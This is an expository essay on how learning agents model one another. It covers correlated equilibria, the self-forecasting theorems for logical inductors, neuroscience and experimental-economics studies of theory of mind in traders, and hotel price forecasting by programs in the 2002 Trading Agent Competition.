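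In Chicken, two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve or go straight. Suppose driver A goes straight on 100 days when it gives B an 80 percent chance of swerving, and on 300 days when it gives B a 90 percent chance. If the forecasts are calibrated, B swerves on about 350 of those 400 days, or 87.5 percent. If going straight is A's best reply to both 80 and 90 percent, it is also the best reply to anything in between. The same reasoning applies to every move of every player, so the long-run pattern of play is a correlated equilibrium.

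A needs to know its own payoffs and how often B swerves, but not what B wants or believes, so a model of B's behaviour is enough. Relying on one can preserve habits that began for no good reason. In the post's example, a rich trader inside A's market makes swerving look bad on even days, and another does the same inside B's market on odd days. Each driver learns to swerve on the days when the other goes straight. The pattern could continue after both traders had gone broke, because any driver who departed from it would crash. The post offers this as a plausible sketch and does not prove it.

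Its main argument fails when one player is much stronger than the other. Suppose the weaker player earns a dollar if two coins show different faces, a cent if both show heads, and nothing if both show tails. The stronger player wants the coins to match, and has enough computing power to work out the weaker player's choice in advance. The weaker player can win the dollar only on rare days when it experiments at random, so it settles for heads and a cent. This isn't an equilibrium, because tails would earn it a dollar if the other coin stayed on heads. The stronger player profits from modelling the weaker one, but it does so by running the weaker player's calculation and needs no separate theory of that player's goals.

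The post excludes such cases by assuming that a player's own move eventually gives it no evidence about the others' moves. A commenter asks whether anyone has proved this for any interesting case, such as two identical players. The assumption may well be false for identical players, since each one's choice is good evidence about the other's. The post also leaves open when play would approach a Nash equilibrium, a stricter kind in which the players' choices are independent. In some games, a small departure from the only Nash equilibrium gives players reasons to move further away.

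Other learning agents can end up outside the correlated equilibria. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, so the only correlated equilibrium is for both to defect. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023) proves that two agents of the kind it defines can learn to cooperate in this game. It contrasts them with players who use fictitious play, where each player chooses the best reply to the opponent's past moves and always ends up defecting.

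## How a logical inductor forecasts its own prices

The example of the trader with two price thresholds showed that a logical inductor's prices can't swing forever. To turn that idea into a proof, Garrabrant and colleagues have to make the trader's orders continuous and limit its risk.

Suppose the price of a sentence keeps falling below 45 cents and rising above 55. The trader starts to buy at 47.5 cents. At 46 cents, it buys 60 percent of what it still needs to hold a full share, and at 45 it buys the rest. It starts to sell at 52.5 cents and sells everything it has left at 55. As a result, part of its holding may earn only 5 cents a share on each swing, but its total gain is still unlimited if the swings never end.

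The trader never holds more than one share, so it can never be down by more than 47.5 cents. A trader who bought a share on every cheap day might buy 10 shares before one rise, 100 before the next and 1,000 before the one after that. Each batch would make a profit, but the amount at risk would grow without limit, so the strategy wouldn't meet the definition of exploitation.

This trader makes no forecasts. It needs suitable thresholds, but the list of traders includes one for every pair of fractions, and the proof requires only that one of those pairs be suitable.

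Convergence is a weak guarantee, since a price can be badly wrong for a very long time before it settles. The self-forecasting theorems concern a sequence of sentences φ₁, φ₂, φ₃, …, one for each day, that a polynomial-time program can write out. They describe how the market prices φ_n on day n itself, once n is large.

### Sentences about prices

A logical inductor is a computer program, and arithmetic can describe what programs output. The market can therefore trade sentences like "the price of φ on day 100 is above 70 cents", with the program's source code written into the sentence. A theorem called Introspection covers sentences about today's prices. Write P_n(φ_n) for the price of φ_n on day n, and choose bounds a_n and b_n and a margin δ_n that shrinks to zero. There are then errors ε_n, which also shrink to zero, such that

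P_n("a_n < P_n(φ_n) < b_n") > 1 − ε_n when P_n(φ_n) is inside the bounds by more than δ_n, and

P_n("a_n < P_n(φ_n) < b_n") < ε_n when P_n(φ_n) is outside them by at least δ_n.

True sentences about today's prices cost nearly a dollar and false ones cost almost nothing, except when a price is very close to the bound the sentence gives. Suppose φ_n costs 72 cents, but a share in "φ_n costs between 70 and 75 cents today" costs only 60. A trader can see both prices, so it can buy the second share and gain 40 cents once the deductive process proves that sentence. If such errors kept occurring, the trader would exploit the market. It only needs to compare the two prices, not know why φ_n costs 72 cents.

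Some sentences about prices refer to themselves. A standard result in logic, Gödel's diagonal lemma, makes it possible to write a sentence χ_n that means "my price on day n is below 80 cents". A high price makes this sentence false and a low price makes it true, so it might seem that no price can be right. The theorem called Paradox Resistance gives the answer. If χ_n is provably equivalent to P_n(χ_n) < p, then

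lim P_n(χ_n) = p,

which here is 80 cents.

To see why, suppose the price is 70 cents. Then the sentence is true, and anyone who buys it gains 30 cents. If the price is 90 cents, the sentence is false, and anyone who sells it gains 90 cents. A trader can recognise both cases from the price alone, so neither can persist.

At exactly 80 cents the sentence is false, so selling there would be profitable too. But a trader can't sell at 80 and buy just below it, because its order would have to jump. Traders with steeper and steeper schedules force the price closer to 80, until no efficient trader can tell which side it is on. The price should be just below 80 about four times in five. If it were below on 90 days out of 100, a trader who bought every time would make an average of 10 cents a share. If it were below on only 70, a seller would make 10 cents. (The guarantee is slightly weaker than this.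 The proportion of true sentences comes back close to 80 percent again and again, but it may wander in between.)

This limits how well any trader can model the market. Suppose a polynomial-time trader could calculate P_n(χ_n) exactly before placing its order. It could then buy a fixed number of shares if the answer was below 80 cents and sell that number otherwise, without its order jumping as the market price varied. It would make at least 20 cents a share every time, which a logical inductor rules out. So no trader on the list can work out all the market's prices in advance, although many could predict that this one will be about 80 cents.

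### Today's price and a later one

To compare today's price with a later one, we need a way to read an expected price from the market. For a quantity X between 0 and 1, Garrabrant and colleagues average the prices of n contracts:

E_n(X) = (1/n) × [P_n("X > 0") + P_n("X > 1/n") + … + P_n("X > (n − 1)/n")].

If the four contracts cost 100, 80, 50 and 10 cents on day 4, the expected value of X is their average price, 60 cents. A quarter of a share in each contract pays roughly X in total, and the approximation improves with more contracts. X can be the output of any program that provably gives a number between 0 and 1, including a future market price.

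Let f(n) be a later day, such as n + 1, 2n or 2ⁿ. The theorem called Expected Future Expectations states that

E_n(X_n) ≈ E_n("E_{f(n)}(X_n)"),

where ≈ means that the difference shrinks to zero as n grows. No Expected Net Update is the same result for the price of a sentence:

P_n(φ_n) ≈ E_n("P_{f(n)}(φ_n)").

If the contracts on a sentence's later price imply an average of 60 cents, the sentence should already cost about 60 cents today.

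Suppose a share in a sentence costs 50 cents, while a bundle of contracts on the sentence's price on day f(n) costs 60. A trader can buy the share, sell the bundle, and reverse both trades on day f(n). By then the bundle is a bet on the current price, so by Introspection it costs about as much as the share, and the trader keeps about 10 cents.

| Price on day f(n) | Gain on the share | Gain on the bundle | Total |
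|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | −30 | +40 | +10 |
| 60 | +10 | 0 | +10 |
| 90 | +40 | −30 | +10 |

The trader makes 10 cents wherever the price goes. This is a resale, like the trades Keynes described, but the trader has no forecast of its own. It profits because the market's prices contain a forecast that doesn't match the current price.

The trader in the proof can't repeat the trade every day at full size, because its money may be tied up for too long. Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of a trader that spends a dollar every day and eventually sells each purchase for two dollars, but can't sell what it bought on day n until day 4n. By day 1,000 it has spent $1,000 and taken in only about $500. Its debt grows forever, even though every purchase eventually makes money. The trader in the proof avoids this by limiting the total size of its open trades.

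### Why the reward shrinks

Suppose a polynomial-time program keeps finding trades that are certain to return at least some fixed amount, say 2 cents, per share. In the same proof, Garrabrant and colleagues prove that α_k, the number of shares in the k-th trade, must shrink to zero. Since the program buys in proportion to how clearly a price is wrong, errors of any fixed size eventually stop if they follow a pattern that an efficient program can find.

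When trades close quickly, a logical inductor's pricing errors can't shrink too slowly. Suppose a trader can make a certain profit of 10/n cents on its n-th trade, with each trade closing before the next one opens. It makes 10 cents, then 5, then 3.3. After a million trades it has only $1.44, but its total profit grows without limit, so the definition of a logical inductor rules this out. If the profit is 10/n² cents instead, the total never passes 16.5 cents, which the definition allows.

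A trader that forecasts prices well is therefore paid only while the market forecasts them badly, and its own trades help remove the errors. Once prices reflect a pattern, a sophisticated forecaster makes no more from it than a program that assumes tomorrow's price will equal today's. Each forecaster can make only a limited amount, but forecasters as a group may go on earning, because new traders keep joining and may find patterns that earlier ones missed.

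Computing costs a trader nothing here, so a forecaster that has run out of errors to exploit keeps its winnings. In a real market, computing costs money. If each trade in the 10/n² example cost a tenth of a cent to find, the trader would break even on the tenth trade and lose money on every trade after that. It would do better to stop, and the errors could then come back if nobody replaced it. By Grossman and Stiglitz's argument, errors would have to stay large enough to cover the cost of finding them, leaving a small reward for forecasting prices.

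### Trusting later prices

No Expected Net Update doesn't guarantee that later prices will be accurate. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) gives an extreme example. Suppose a sentence costs 50 cents, and today's prices imply that it will later cost nothing if it is true and a dollar if it is false. The later price would be as wrong as possible, but its expected value would still be 50 cents, as the theorem requires.

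The conditional version of the theorem excludes this case by giving more weight to some possible futures than to others. Let w_{f(n)} be a weight between 0 and 1 that depends, without jumps, on prices up to day f(n). Then

E_n("X_n × w_{f(n)}") ≈ E_n("E_{f(n)}(X_n) × w_{f(n)}").

In the extreme case, let X be 1 if the sentence is true and 0 if it is false, and let the weight be 1 when the later price is near a dollar and 0 when it is near zero. The left side is zero, because the sentence is false whenever its later price is near a dollar. The right side is 50 cents, and a logical inductor can't keep making an error like that.

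The theorem called Self-Trust follows the same idea. Let 1(φ_n) be 1 if φ_n is true and 0 otherwise, and let w be a weight that rises from 0 to 1 as the later price P_{f(n)}(φ_n) goes from p_n to p_n + δ_n. Then

E_n("1(φ_n) × w") ≳ p_n × E_n("w"),

where ≳ means "at least, apart from an error that shrinks to zero". Roughly, if we learned that a sentence would later cost more than p, its chance of being true should be at least p. Suppose φ_n costs 20 cents today and has a one-in-ten chance of later costing more than 95. A contract that pays only if φ_n is true and its price gets that high should then cost at least 9.5 cents.

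The weight has to rise gradually because of sentences like χ_n. One such sentence is "my price on day f(n) is below 50 cents". If we learn today that its price will be exactly 50 cents, we know the sentence is false, so we shouldn't defer to that price. If we learn only that the price will be extremely close to 50 cents, we can't tell whether it will be below 50 cents, and a probability of about one half is right.

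Later prices should also be better, because polynomial-time traders have more time to compute on later days. *Logical Inductors contain Logical Inductors over other complexity classes* uses the prices on days 4, 16, 256, 65,536 and so on, where the n-th day in the series is 2 to the power 2ⁿ. These prices form a logical inductor that even exponential-time traders can't exploit, because by day 65,536, for example, a polynomial-time trader has enough time to copy what an exponential-time trader would do in its fourth round.

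Trust can fail for the price a sentence eventually settles at, which may be impossible to compute. Garrabrant (2016), in *Logical Inductors that trust their limits*, imagines adding an instruction to the market's program that sets every price to zero forever if the axioms of arithmetic turn out to contradict each other. The axioms are consistent, so the instruction never runs, but they can't be used to prove that. Suppose the price of "arithmetic is consistent" settles at 90 cents. Then an obvious truth like "1 = 1" will cost about a dollar, but a contract on its final price will cost about 90 cents.

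A trader who sells the sentence and buys the contracts would gain 10 cents if arithmetic is consistent and lose 90 cents if it is not. No theorem ever rules out the loss, so the trader's risk would grow each time it repeated the trade. Garrabrant asks whether some other logical inductor avoids the problem. A commenter offered a proof but later marked one of its steps as false.

### Why average beliefs behave differently

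No Expected Net Update resembles the law of iterated expectations, which a single coherent person's beliefs obey, so the prices of a logical inductor come to behave like the beliefs of one such person. *Diachronic Coherence and Radical Probabilism* (Skyrms, 2006) derives a version of the law, the martingale property, from the requirement that degrees of belief be coherent over time.

The average belief of many people need not behave this way. In the vote-share example based on Allen, Morris and Shin's model, the traders' average estimate was 50, but on average they expected the average estimate to be 45. The market in that example differs from a logical inductor in several ways.

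| | Allen and colleagues' market | Logical inductor |
|---|---|---|
| What traders see | Public news, prices and a private estimate | The same price history for everyone |
| How long they can hold | Until the next trading date | As long as they like |
| Attitude to risk | They dislike it | Any risk is acceptable if total losses are limited |
| Supply from outside | Varies at random | None |
| Contracts on later prices | None | One for every sentence about a price |
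| When the result holds | On every date before the last | In the limit |

Private estimates cause the gap between the average and the traders' guesses about it. If everyone in the example had seen only the poll, every estimate would have been 40, and so would everyone's guess about the average. Traders in a logical inductor can also know different things, since one program may contain a quick test for prime numbers that another lacks. But the theorems compare one price with another instead of averaging the traders' beliefs, and many of the traders have no beliefs.

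The two results are compatible. In Allen and colleagues' model, too, today's price matches the average forecast of the next price, apart from the effect of random supply, but it moves away from the average estimate of the contract's final payout. Prediction markets have traders with private evidence who may want to sell early, and they rarely offer contracts on their own future prices. The theorems about logical inductors therefore give no reason to expect prediction market prices to be free of the beauty-contest effect.

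### Does the market have a model of itself?

There is a good argument that a logical inductor has what we would call self-knowledge in a person. Its prices give estimates of the market's present prices, its later prices, and how far to rely on the later ones. It even assigns sensible prices to statements designed to make any price wrong.

The argument extends to other agents. If a polynomial-time program can write out a series of theorems, the market prices the nth theorem near a dollar by day n, even if its proof won't appear until much later. Suppose it is provable that a certain trader buys on every day numbered 2ⁿ. If the market has learned the pattern by day 100, the sentence saying that the trader will buy on day 2¹⁰⁰ should already be priced near a dollar, even though that day is too far off for anyone to observe the purchase. In this sense the prices contain a model of the trader's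 behaviour, and they could contain one of any other program whose behaviour follows a pattern that is easy to write down.

The opposing argument is that no trader needs to have any of this knowledge. The traders described above wait for a price to cross a threshold, compare a price with a sentence about that price, or buy a share and sell a bundle. Garrabrant and colleagues think that keeping the traders small is one of the main reasons their method works. For instance, the trader who compared a sentence with its double negation made a profit without knowing whether the sentence was true. Enough small corrections like this can make the prices accurate about the market even if no trader models the market.

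I think both arguments are right, because the first is about prices and the second is about traders. The second matters more here because market selection acts on traders. Wentworth's caution also applies to prices on sentences about the market itself. The accuracy of those prices is not evidence that the market's successful traders model the market or each other.

The proofs show that if a certain kind of error continued, some simple trader would exploit it, but not that simple traders correct such errors in practice. A larger program that simulated its rivals might find the error first and take most of the profit. The theorems don't establish how often that happens, since they hold only in the limit and give no useful bound on how long the market takes to learn. They also guarantee nothing about an isolated sentence, or about a pattern that takes too long to compute.

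An experiment could settle some of this. Garrabrant and colleagues suggest trying a practical logical inductor with very fast traders and a narrow range of sentences, using standard approximation methods to find the prices. An experimenter could include some traders that simulate their rivals, record who makes money from each kind of error, and then rerun the market without the simulators to see whether its forecasts of its own prices get worse.

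## Human traders and the skill of reading others

Traders in a logical inductor can profit without insight into one another. People already have some insight into other people, and may use it in a market even where a simple rule would work. Bruguier (2008), in *Encoding of Financial Signals in the Human Brain*, proposed that people make sense of stock markets by thinking about the minds behind the trades rather than by mathematics. Psychologists have tests of theory of mind, so economists can check whether people who score well on these tests also forecast prices well or earn more by trading.

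### Watching insiders trade

For *Exploring the Nature of “Trader Intuition”*, Bruguier, Quartz and Bossaerts (2010) used recordings of a market in which 20 students traded a stock that paid between 1 and 50 cents, with every amount equally likely. In 11 of the 13 five-minute sessions, between 2 and 16 of the traders were insiders, who received a clue within 10 cents of the true payment. The other two sessions had no insiders. In one session with insiders, the clue was 43 cents, so they knew the stock would pay at least 33 cents and could safely buy at 25, which looked like a fair price to everyone else.

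Eighteen new people watched replays of these sessions in a brain scanner. According to the study's *Internet Appendix*, they saw offers to buy and sell as moving circles and pressed a key whenever a trade occurred. Before each replay they learned whether there were insiders and bet on a high or a low payment, but they couldn't trade after that. The paracingulate cortex, a brain region that is often active when people think about what others intend, responded more strongly to prices far from 25 cents when there were insiders. Parts of the brain linked to emotion did the same. Areas used for arithmetic and logic showed no difference between the two kinds of session.

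The scans don't establish that the viewers were thinking about the insiders. A price far from 25 cents is informative about the payment only if insiders are trading, so viewers had more reason to watch the price closely in those sessions, even if they treated it like a reading on a gauge. Bossaerts, Suzuki and O'Doherty acknowledge in a later review, *Perception of intentionality in investor attitudes towards financial risks* (2019), that the same region is active when people infer a hidden physical quantity from noisy outcomes. The lack of a difference in the arithmetic areas is also weak evidence, because the viewers didn't need to calculate anything, and any calculation they did in both kinds of session would cancel out in the comparison.

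A third group, of 43 people, did a forecasting task and three other tests for money. In the forecasting task, the replay stopped at regular intervals and participants predicted whether the trading price ten seconds later would be higher, lower or the same.

| Test | What participants did | Correlation with forecasting score |
|---|---|---|
| Moving shapes | Watched a film of geometric shapes and predicted whether two of them would move closer together | 0.35 |
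| Eyes | Chose one of four words to describe what a person was thinking or feeling, from a photograph of the eyes | 0.30 |
| Mathematics and logic | Solved seven problems, with 30 seconds for each | None found |

The shapes film comes from a 1944 experiment by Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel. Most viewers see a large triangle bullying a small one until a circle steps in, and this story helps them predict the movements, although the shapes have no intentions.

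A correlation of 0.35 means that scores on the shapes test account for about 12 percent of the variation in forecasting scores. Because the study had only 43 people, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.06 to 0.59. A sample of that size would fail to detect a true correlation of 0.2 between mathematical ability and forecasting about three times in four, so mathematical ability could still help a little.

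The shapes test and the forecasting task also had similar formats. In both, participants watched shapes move around a screen until the film stopped, then had five seconds to press one of three arrow keys, and earned a dollar for a correct answer. Someone good at following moving objects could do well on both without thinking about anyone's intentions. The eyes test had a different format, but its correlation was barely statistically significant.

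### A statistical route to the same skill

Bruguier and colleagues also found a pattern in the recorded prices that they think may help people read markets with insiders. Price changes showed persistence of the kind described by GARCH, a standard statistical model in which a large change, up or down, makes another large change more likely. In an illustrative version, the variance of the next price change is

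0.2 + 0.3 × (last change)² + 0.5 × (previous variance).

If the previous variance was 1 and the price has just moved by 3 cents, the new variance is 3.4, so the next change is typically about 1.8 cents. If the price did not move, the next change is typically about 0.8 cents.

This helps in a task where "the same" is one of the answers, even though it doesn't show which way the price will move. Suppose the price stays the same 60 percent of the time after a quiet spell and 20 percent after a busy one, and is otherwise equally likely to rise or fall. If the two kinds of spell are equally common, a forecaster who always answers "the same" is right 40 percent of the time, while one who answers "the same" after quiet spells and "higher" after busy ones is right 50 percent.

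If insiders make the persistence stronger, a forecaster could also use it to detect them. All of this requires only a model of prices. People who do well on the shapes test may just be quick to notice such patterns, in which case the test would predict forecasting skill even if nobody in the experiment was working out what other traders were thinking.

### Forecasting what the asset is worth

The participants in that experiment forecast the next price, which is what a reseller needs to know. *Forecasting Skills in Experimental Markets* (Corgnet, Deck and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment in which 125 people forecast whether an asset would finally pay 50, 240 or 490 points, as someone holding to resolution would. Each participant viewed 60 past markets for 30 seconds each and assigned probabilities to the three values. Some participants saw only a finished chart of prices, while others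 saw a replay, the waiting orders, or both.

Participants also took the shapes test, an intelligence test made up of visual puzzles, and a personality questionnaire. The questionnaire included a measure of manipulativeness, typically with items such as whether they would pretend to like someone to get favours. The table shows how the forecasting error changed for someone who scored one standard deviation above average, which is higher than about 84 percent of people. A negative number means a better forecast. The p-value in brackets is the chance of an effect at least that large if the trait made no difference.

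| Trait | Prices close to true value | Prices far from true value |
|---|---|---|
| Shapes test, chart only | −3.6 (0.13) | −3.5 (0.17) |
| Shapes test, replay or orders | −4.5 (0.02) | −1.3 (0.63) |
| Shapes test, replay and orders | −5.6 (0.04) | +6.5 (0.06) |
| Intelligence | −3.3 (0.04) | −0.4 (0.82) |
| Manipulativeness | +2.9 (0.09) | −5.1 (0.01) |

People who did well on the shapes test made better forecasts when prices were roughly right. When prices were badly wrong and the display showed the most information, they seem to have made worse ones, perhaps because they saw meaning in movements that had none. These effects are small, whereas moving from accurate to inaccurate market prices raised the average error by 138 points, whoever was forecasting. The evidence is also borderline. After correcting for the four main tests, only the result for manipulativeness passed the usual 5 percent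 threshold, though all four passed at 6 percent.

Manipulative people may do well in mispriced markets because they suspect other traders of trying to mislead them, which would be a kind of model of those traders' goals. But a general distrust of prices would produce the same numbers, because it helps when prices are wrong and hurts when they are right.

Two further questions provide the most direct evidence on whether the shapes test measures insight into traders. After every five markets, participants guessed which of three ways information had been distributed among the traders. A person who scored one standard deviation above average on the shapes test gave the right answer about two percentage points more probability than an average scorer did. Participants also guessed how many of the traders had done well on a test of careful reasoning, but high scorers on the shapes test were no better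 at this.

The eyes test did not predict forecasting skill in this study, and its scores were unrelated to those on the shapes test. If both tests measure theory of mind, they must measure different parts of it. The eyes test may also be unreliable, since participants' scores on a short version correlated at only 0.26 with their earlier scores on the full one. But it does seem to measure something useful outside markets. *Dynamic investment and coordination in teams* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment by Ridinger and McBride in which the test predicted cooperation between anonymous players, apparently because high scorers had more accurate beliefs about what others would do.

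Corgnet and colleagues conclude that forecasting skill is real, because measurable traits predict it. But their participants didn't get better with practice, although they learned the right answer after each market. Men's errors were 5.6 points smaller than women's, even after accounting for intelligence, personality, attitude to risk and the shapes test. Some difference that the study didn't measure must have caused this gap, which was as large as the largest benefit from the shapes test. Other unmeasured differences could explain the shapes result too.

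### From forecasting to trading

Traders have to act on forecasts as well as make them. Corgnet, DeSantis and Porter (2018), in *What Makes a Good Trader?*, found that three abilities contribute to performance in laboratory markets. Fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar abstract problems, helps traders draw statistical inferences. Cognitive reflection is the habit of checking the first answer that comes to mind. For example, if five machines make five parts in five minutes, 100 machines need five minutes to make 100 parts, but many people answer 100 minutes. Theory of mind, which the study measured with the eyes test, helps traders judge how much information an order contains.

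The second and third abilities were complementary, meaning that each was worth more to people who had the other. The market rules, described in the forecasting study that reused these recordings, help explain why. Twelve traders dealt in an asset worth 50, 240 or 490, with probabilities of 35, 45 and 20 percent. In one type of market, half the traders received a clue that ruled out one of the two wrong values, and the other half received a clue that ruled out the other.

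| Clue | Average value, given the clue |
|---|---|
| Not 50 | 317 |
| Not 240 | 210 |
| Not 490 | 157 |

Suppose you know that the asset isn't worth 50, and you see several people offering to sell at 180. Based on your clue alone, any price up to 317 is good. But traders with the clue "not 240" should want at least 210, so the sellers have probably been told "not 490". Together, the two clues mean that the asset is worth 240, so if you kept buying at prices up to 317, you would lose as much as 77 on each unit.

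A trader who takes the offers for noise never starts on this reasoning, and one who senses that the sellers know something but can't work out what it implies doesn't get to 240 either. An earlier version of the paper, *What makes a good trader?* (2016), also makes the point that understanding the quality of a signal is useful only to traders who can process it.

A trader could replace both abilities with a tally of past markets. They would learn from it that when they hold the clue "not 50" and others sell below 200, the asset is usually worth 240. But the recorded sessions contained at most about 17 markets, and a given combination of clues came up in only some of them. As in the guessing games, a trader who thinks about other people's reasons needs fewer examples.

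The effect of theory of mind on earnings is less certain. In a working paper with a similar title, Corgnet, DeSantis and Porter (2015) reported that it had only a marginal effect on performance, and that biases such as overconfidence mattered more. The two results are compatible. If theory of mind were worth $4 to the half of traders who could process what they noticed, and nothing to the rest, its average effect would be only $2 and harder to detect. But the emphasis changed a good deal between versions, so the complementarity needs to be confirmed with new traders. Bossaerts and colleagues, who strongly support the idea that theory of mind matters in markets, interpret this research as showing that it helps people predict prices more than it helps them make money.

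### Riding a bubble

A trader could even lose money by using theory of mind in the wrong market. *In the Mind of the Market* (De Martino, O'Doherty and colleagues, 2013) analysed data from 21 male students whose brains were scanned while they traded in replays of six laboratory markets. A share paid an average dividend of 24 cents in each of 15 periods and was then worthless, so its value fell steadily from $3.60. The price followed this value down in three of the markets and rose far above it in the other three.

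In period 6, for example, the remaining dividends were worth $2.40. A student who paid $3.50 for a share could expect to lose $1.10 by keeping it, and would make money only by selling it before the price collapsed. The students who paid the most above value earned less in the bubble markets.

During bubbles, two brain regions responded more strongly to the value of a student's portfolio. One is involved in valuing things, and the other, the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex, includes the area Bruguier and colleagues had singled out. Fourteen of the students later took the eyes test, and those with higher scores tended to have a stronger response in the second region during bubbles, with a correlation of 0.57. The correlation in the other markets was 0.32, but with 14 people a difference of that size could easily be chance.

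The evidence linking students' skill at reading people to overpaying is indirect. In this analysis, the response in the second region had no relation to how much students overpaid. The connection appeared only when De Martino and colleagues looked at the timing of orders. They counted the orders that arrived in each of 24 short intervals and calculated how uneven the counts were. If half the intervals had 8 orders and half had 12, their statistic would be about 9, which is normal for a steady flow. If the counts were 4 and 16, it would be about 92, far above 36, the level at which a steady flow becomes doubtful.

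Uneven orders can be a sign that some traders have inside information. In bubble markets, students whose dorsomedial prefrontal cortex responded more strongly to this unevenness also tended to overpay more, with a correlation of 0.68. Nobody in these markets had inside information, and the students knew that, so their brains may have been responding to a false sign of informed trading.

If so, markets would select for people who read others well when there are insiders to detect, but might select against them in a bubble. The losers may mainly be those who can't check what they think they see. Corgnet and colleagues describe a study of bubble markets in which Andreas Hefti and others (2018) use "semiotic" for traders who read messages into meaningless trends. Getting out of a bubble in time may depend on something else. In another experiment, discussed by Bossaerts and colleagues, activity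 in the anterior insula, a brain region involved in sensing risk and one's own heartbeat, rose before traders exited at a good time.

### The market as a person

Bossaerts and colleagues draw on these experiments to propose that people treat a financial market as if it were a single agent with beliefs and desires. Commentators do this openly when they write that the market is nervous. This tendency could also explain some common mistakes. People who try to act randomly tend to switch too often, so someone who thinks of the market as a person might expect a run of price rises to end sooner than it does.

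Bossaerts and colleagues don't think markets really have intentions, and they don't claim that treating markets as if they did is profitable. A goal model of the market is also different from a goal model of a trader. The orders in the insider experiment came from 20 people with different holdings, and in most sessions only some of them had a clue, so one set of beliefs and desires may not fit them all. Someone who imagines "the market" wanting to go up may find price patterns easier to remember, but that doesn't mean they know anything about the people trading.

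Brain scans can't easily tell these possibilities apart. The temporoparietal junction, another region often linked to theory of mind, is also active during other kinds of thinking, and according to *A neural signature of adaptive mentalization* (2026), its activity can't be used to infer that people are thinking about other minds. Disrupting the region is more informative than scanning it. In a 2017 experiment by Christopher Hill and colleagues, players took the part of an employee who may shirk or an employer who may inspect. When a magnetic pulse disrupted the temporoparietal junction, players stopped trying to influence what their opponents believed.

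That is good evidence that people use this region to outwit a single opponent. A similar result for price forecasting would show that people use it there too, but a program might still forecast prices as well by other means. The statistic that De Martino and colleagues used to track signs of intention in the market is only a count of orders, which a program can calculate without representing any trader.

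## Forecasting hotel prices in the 2002 Trading Agent Competition

The designers of a trading program can say exactly how it forecasts a price, which people can't do for their own forecasts. In the Trading Agent Competition, a tournament for such programs first held in 2000, researchers have compared price models with a goal model on the same task. In the 2002 game, eight programs acted as travel agents for eight clients each. A program's score was the value of its clients' trips minus what it spent on them.

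A trip was worth 1,000 points, minus 100 for each day the client's arrival or departure missed the preferred date. Staying in the better of two hotels added 50 to 150 points, depending on the client, and entertainment tickets also added points.

Flight prices started between 250 and 400 and tended to rise, regardless of what the programs did. On average, all eight finalists bought more than half of their flights within 45 seconds. Hotel prices depended on the programs' bids. Each hotel had 16 rooms a night and sold each night's rooms in a separate ascending auction. The 16 highest bids won, and every winner paid the lowest winning bid. From the fourth minute of the 12-minute game, one randomly chosen hotel auction closed each minute. Programs rarely bid seriously on hotels before then, so they had to forecast hotel prices to choose their flights.

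Suppose a client wants to arrive on day 1 and leave on day 3, flights cost the same every day, and a program expects the cheaper hotel to charge 28 for the first night and 76 for the second. Staying both nights would cost 104. Leaving a day early would cost 28 for the room and add a 100-point penalty for missing the client's preferred date, so the program buys a flight home on day 3. If the second night then sells for 200, the shorter trip would have been 100 points better, but the program can't resell the ticket.

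### Three ways to forecast a price

Wellman, Reeves and colleagues surveyed the teams after the tournament and found 13 programs that explicitly forecast hotel prices (*Price Prediction in a Trading Agent Competition*, 2004). Ten relied on past prices, usually a plain average. Harami averaged prices from the last 200 games, and cuhk averaged prices from the last ten. SouthamptonTAC had separate price lists for competitive, semi-competitive and non-competitive games, and chose one based on how recent games had gone.

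Two programs learned how prices depended on the details of each game. kavayaH had a neural network for each hotel and night, with inputs such as whether the prices of flights into town on days 1 and 2 differed by more than 50. *Decision-Theoretic Bidding Based on Learned Density Models in Simultaneous, Interacting Auctions* (Stone, Schapire and colleagues, 2003) describes ATTac, which learned a probability distribution over hotel prices from flight prices and auction closing times. In the semifinals and finals, where opponents could be identified, ATTac also had a yes-or-no input for whether each rival was playing. It could use this to learn that prices were usually higher when a certain program was playing, without representing that program's goals.

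Walverine, the University of Michigan's program, used no past hotel prices. It calculated the prices at which the game's 64 clients, each taking the best trip available, would want exactly 16 rooms in each hotel each night. (It did use average prices of entertainment tickets from the previous year's finals.)

Walverine knew the preferences of its own eight clients. For the other 56 it used the rules of the game, under which a client was equally likely to have any of ten pairs of dates and any premium between 50 and 150. For each pair of dates, it found the best trip in each hotel at a set of trial prices. Suppose the best trip in the cheaper hotel came out 80 points ahead before counting the premium. A client would then choose the cheaper hotel if the premium was below 80, which has a 30 percent chance. By adding up such chances, Walverine estimated how many rooms the unknown clients would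 want. It then changed each trial price according to the rule

new price = old price + α × (rooms wanted − 16),

where α is a positive number that shrank with each repetition. If clients wanted 20 rooms, the price rose, and if they wanted 12, it fell. After 300 repetitions, supply and demand were usually close to balance, though an exact balance may not exist because clients need whole rooms on consecutive nights.

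This is a very simple goal model. It assumes that rivals want good trips for their clients and respond to prices, and it leaves out any attempt to influence prices or outguess other programs. Cheng, Leung and colleagues (2003) say in *Walverine* that they don't believe rival programs behave this way. The model also represents the seven rivals together, as one average client counted 56 times.

### How accurate the forecasts were

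Wellman and colleagues compared the forecasts that programs made at the start of 60 semifinal and final games, or would have made if they had played. One measure was the distance between the eight forecast prices and the eight actual prices. The other counted only errors that led to a worse trip. Let σ(r, p) be the value of trip r minus its cost at prices p, and let r*(p) be the best trip at those prices. If the forecast is p̂ and the actual prices are p, the client loses

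σ(r*(p), p) − σ(r*(p̂), p).

In the earlier example, the loss is 100. If the second night had sold for 40, the forecast would have been wrong by 36 but the loss would have been zero, because staying both nights would still have been best. Wellman and colleagues averaged this loss over all the clients a program might have. They called the average the expected value of perfect prediction, and a lower value is better.

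Walverine's forecasts were closer to the actual prices than ATTac's, and ATTac's led to slightly better trips, but neither difference was statistically significant (p = 0.16 and p = 0.18). Walverine beat all the other programs on both measures. Forecasts from Walverine and ATTac also led to better trips than any single price list could have, even one picked with hindsight to suit those 60 games.

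ATTac and Walverine both used flight prices to predict hotel prices, as did kavayaH, the next best forecaster. Cheap flights on a given day attract travellers, who then need hotel rooms. ATTac and kavayaH learned this connection from past games, while Walverine derived it from what clients want. Wellman and colleagues measured how much flight prices mattered by removing that information from Walverine.

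| Information Walverine used | Average loss per client |
|---|---|
| Flight prices and its own clients' preferences | 38.0 |
| Flight prices only | 38.6 |
| Its own clients' preferences only | 47.9 |
| Neither | 49.1 |

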